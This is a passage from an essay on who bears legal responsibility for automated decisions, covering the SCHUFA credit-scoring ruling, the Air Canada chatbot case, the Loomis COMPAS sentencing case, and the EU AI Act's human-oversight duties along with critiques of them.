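Courts have to settle practical questions about automated decisions, such as who must explain a refusal to the person affected or who must pay for a mistake. They can rule on who made a decision without finding out how responsible anyone felt. Their rulings are still relevant to responsibility displacement, because companies and officials often have a reason to tell a court that somebody or something else decided.

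### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores consumers on how likely they are to repay a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics, predicts that each person will behave as her group has, and sends the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

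SCHUFA placed responsibility on the lender rather than on its own software, much like the developers who told Orr and Davis that ethics was up to the client. It was partly right, since a lender could ignore the score, but SCHUFA controlled the scoring rule.

After Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

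In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22 according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the court held that SCHUFA's scoring could itself be an automated decision. It checked three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The court gave the word a broad meaning that includes calculating how likely someone is to pay.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. The court considered only how SCHUFA produced the score, which was automatic, and not what happened at the bank.
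- The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but couldn't, because SCHUFA hadn't told it how the score worked. Each company could truthfully refer her to the other, and she would never learn why she had scored badly.

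The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the court gave no percentage. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants and another, which reads the whole file, rejects 60. SCHUFA calculates the score in the same way for both, but it has clearly made a decision only in the first bank's cases. SCHUFA therefore can't fully know its legal position without knowing how its customers use the score.

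Europe's highest court has made the credit agency answerable without excusing the lender, which still chose to reject people with low scores. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". A loan consultant who relied on the judgment to tell customers that the score decided would be misreading it, although the court said something similar.

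### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to its chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, which the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2023, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

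In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible. He added that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

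The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, not the airline's. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. That argument would also have covered a human employee who gave the wrong advice by phone, so the case is weaker evidence of a company blaming AI than it first appears. It is good evidence of blame avoidance, since the airline was trying not to pay, and of retained control, since the airline could edit the chatbot.

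Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one page over another or check them against each other. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and tribunal fees.

Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, so the ruling does not make a company liable for every mistake its chatbot makes. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a defence, but that defence would depend on the airline's own conduct rather than the chatbot's.

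### A score that may inform a sentence

Judges have more freedom than an airline to say that software influenced them, because a criminal sentence is supposed to rest on many considerations. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS risk assessment, which rated him high on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

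Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. When Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, Horne said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

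Citing the score at sentencing made the decision look better founded, and playing it down at the later hearing protected the decision from challenge. This change fits blame avoidance, but Horne may have been honest both times. A judge can choose a sentence based on the criminal record, notice that the score supports it, and mention both. Horne described his use of COMPAS in roughly this way.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores in future cases. Judges may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports with a score must carry written warnings, including that the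 developer keeps the weights secret and that some studies found the scores disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

### Different decisions or different wording

It is hard to distinguish a risk score that informs a decision from one that determines it. Suppose a judge sends a man to prison if the points against him reach 10, and gives 5 for the crime, 4 for his record and 2 for the risk score. The score adds the fewest points, so the judge can fairly call it one factor among several, but without it the total is 9 and the man gets probation. Real judges don't add up points, but any factor that can change sentences will sometimes decide the outcome.

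Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the line in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, which she defined as depending on it. The judge in the example would probably say that he had only considered the score, even though the outcome depended on it.

The court could easily uphold Loomis's sentence because Horne said the score hadn't mattered. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that this reasoning is circular. Risk scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at them if the scores may not change any.

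The court did allow some uses that would change outcomes. A judge may use a low score to help divert an offender from prison, or use scores to set the terms of supervision. Using a score for diversion doesn't fit easily with the rule that a score can't determine whether someone is incarcerated. The court seems to give judges more freedom to use scores in support of leniency, as Judge Hall did in Esthappan's study.

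Judges can also satisfy the requirement for independent factors too easily. The court noted that COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. Loomis's assessment, for example, recorded that he had returned to custody five or more times while on parole. A judge who cites the score and then cites the defendant's failures under supervision as an independent factor may be counting the same facts twice.

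Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and made judges discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. Judges would find it harder to do that with a stock phrase like those Esthappan heard in court, though they could learn to recite a longer one. Abrahamson also complained that her colleagues didn't understand COMPAS and had refused a brief from the company that made it.

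Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, predicted that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely. This is plausible because a judge can't easily forget a score she has just read. But the rule might change a few decisions, if a judge tries to write down reasons besides the score and can't find any.

The ruling left Loomis's own sentence unchanged and altered only the explanation for it. To find out whether it affected other sentences, researchers could compare defendants with similar records but different scores, before and after the ruling in July 2016. If judges had begun to give the scores less weight, the gap between these defendants' sentences should have shrunk. Judge Hellerstein used a similar comparison in the New York detention case, where he gave more weight to ICE's release rates than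 to its assurance that staff reviewed everyone individually.

### What the affected person gets

Moffatt received the simplest remedy, a payment that roughly made up for the bad advice, about fifteen months after the flights. The CJEU ruled more than five years after OQ's complaint, and it decided only how to read Article 22. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. The judges there had already doubted that it did, because the German law regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them.

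The right to an explanation could still help people in OQ's position more than a refund would. Someone who knows which factors lowered her score can correct a false entry and see that people chose the weights. Where the law allows an automated decision, it must also give her at least the right to state her case to a human reviewer and contest the result. Green points out that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right.

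Loomis did not get the new sentencing hearing he had asked for. His lawyer conceded that Loomis wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge, Horne, had never mentioned COMPAS. Even if Loomis had won, Horne could have imposed the same eleven years without mentioning the score.

### The EU's duties for human overseers

The EU's AI Act tries to act before anyone is harmed, by regulating the people who supervise "high-risk" systems, such as those for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

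- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it.

Organisations that use such a system have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, which reproduces the Act's wording before its 2026 amendments.

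Under these duties, fewer officers would be genuinely unaware that they can override the system. The duties would do less to stop a caseworker from changing an entry to get the score she wants, because Article 14 is mostly about the system's output.

None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. It gave as reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The new timetable is as follows:

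| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit, hiring or policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

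A police force could therefore keep using an old system for more than three years before the Act requires it to provide proper oversight. Article 22 of the data protection regulation already applies, so the SCHUFA ruling is more useful for now.

### Whether oversight protects people or the system

Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm even when organisations follow them. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assumed that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed suggests people can't do so reliably. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong output. Training reduces automation bias but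 doesn't eliminate it.

If that is right, an agency can answer criticism of a bad system by promising that a human will check it, and then keep using it. The human takes the blame for its mistakes. Green's main example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the software hadn't failed, though by his own account it misidentified people 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, but Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible because they had chosen to put such software into use.

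This is Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the Detroit officers had some real control and, as Green accepts, could have investigated more thoroughly. The chief's claim was also partly true, because an investigator who treats a match from a very inaccurate program as proof has made a serious mistake, no matter who bought the program.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit the justification for public approval. Under this proposal, an agency that can't justify an algorithm this way shouldn't use it.

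The best reply to Green is that Article 14 could achieve much the same result if regulators enforce it strictly. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, not just that somebody is present. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reads the word as a hope that a person and a system will decide better together than either would alone. If regulators treat that as a test, a provider whose overseers miss most of the errors would have to redesign the product or withdraw it. The oversight requirement would then give regulators a reason to keep a bad system off the market, rather than giving providers an excuse to sell it. Green accepts that better design may help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

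Overseers can also be useful without predicting better than the algorithm. A clerk can spot that a file lists someone else's debts, even though the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The SCHUFA ruling also weakens Green's objection that organisations can escape Article 22 by having an employee rubber-stamp the result. If a bank nearly always follows the score, involving a bank employee no longer exempts the scoring company from it.

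Much depends on how much the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires. The article sets no error rate, and Green had complained that nobody had defined "meaningful" oversight. Green also argues that even if oversight worked well, leaders would still have someone convenient to blame. Article 26 gives overseers a partial defence against such blame. An employee who has 30 seconds for each case, or whose manager punishes overrides, could reply that her employer never gave her the authority and support the law requires.
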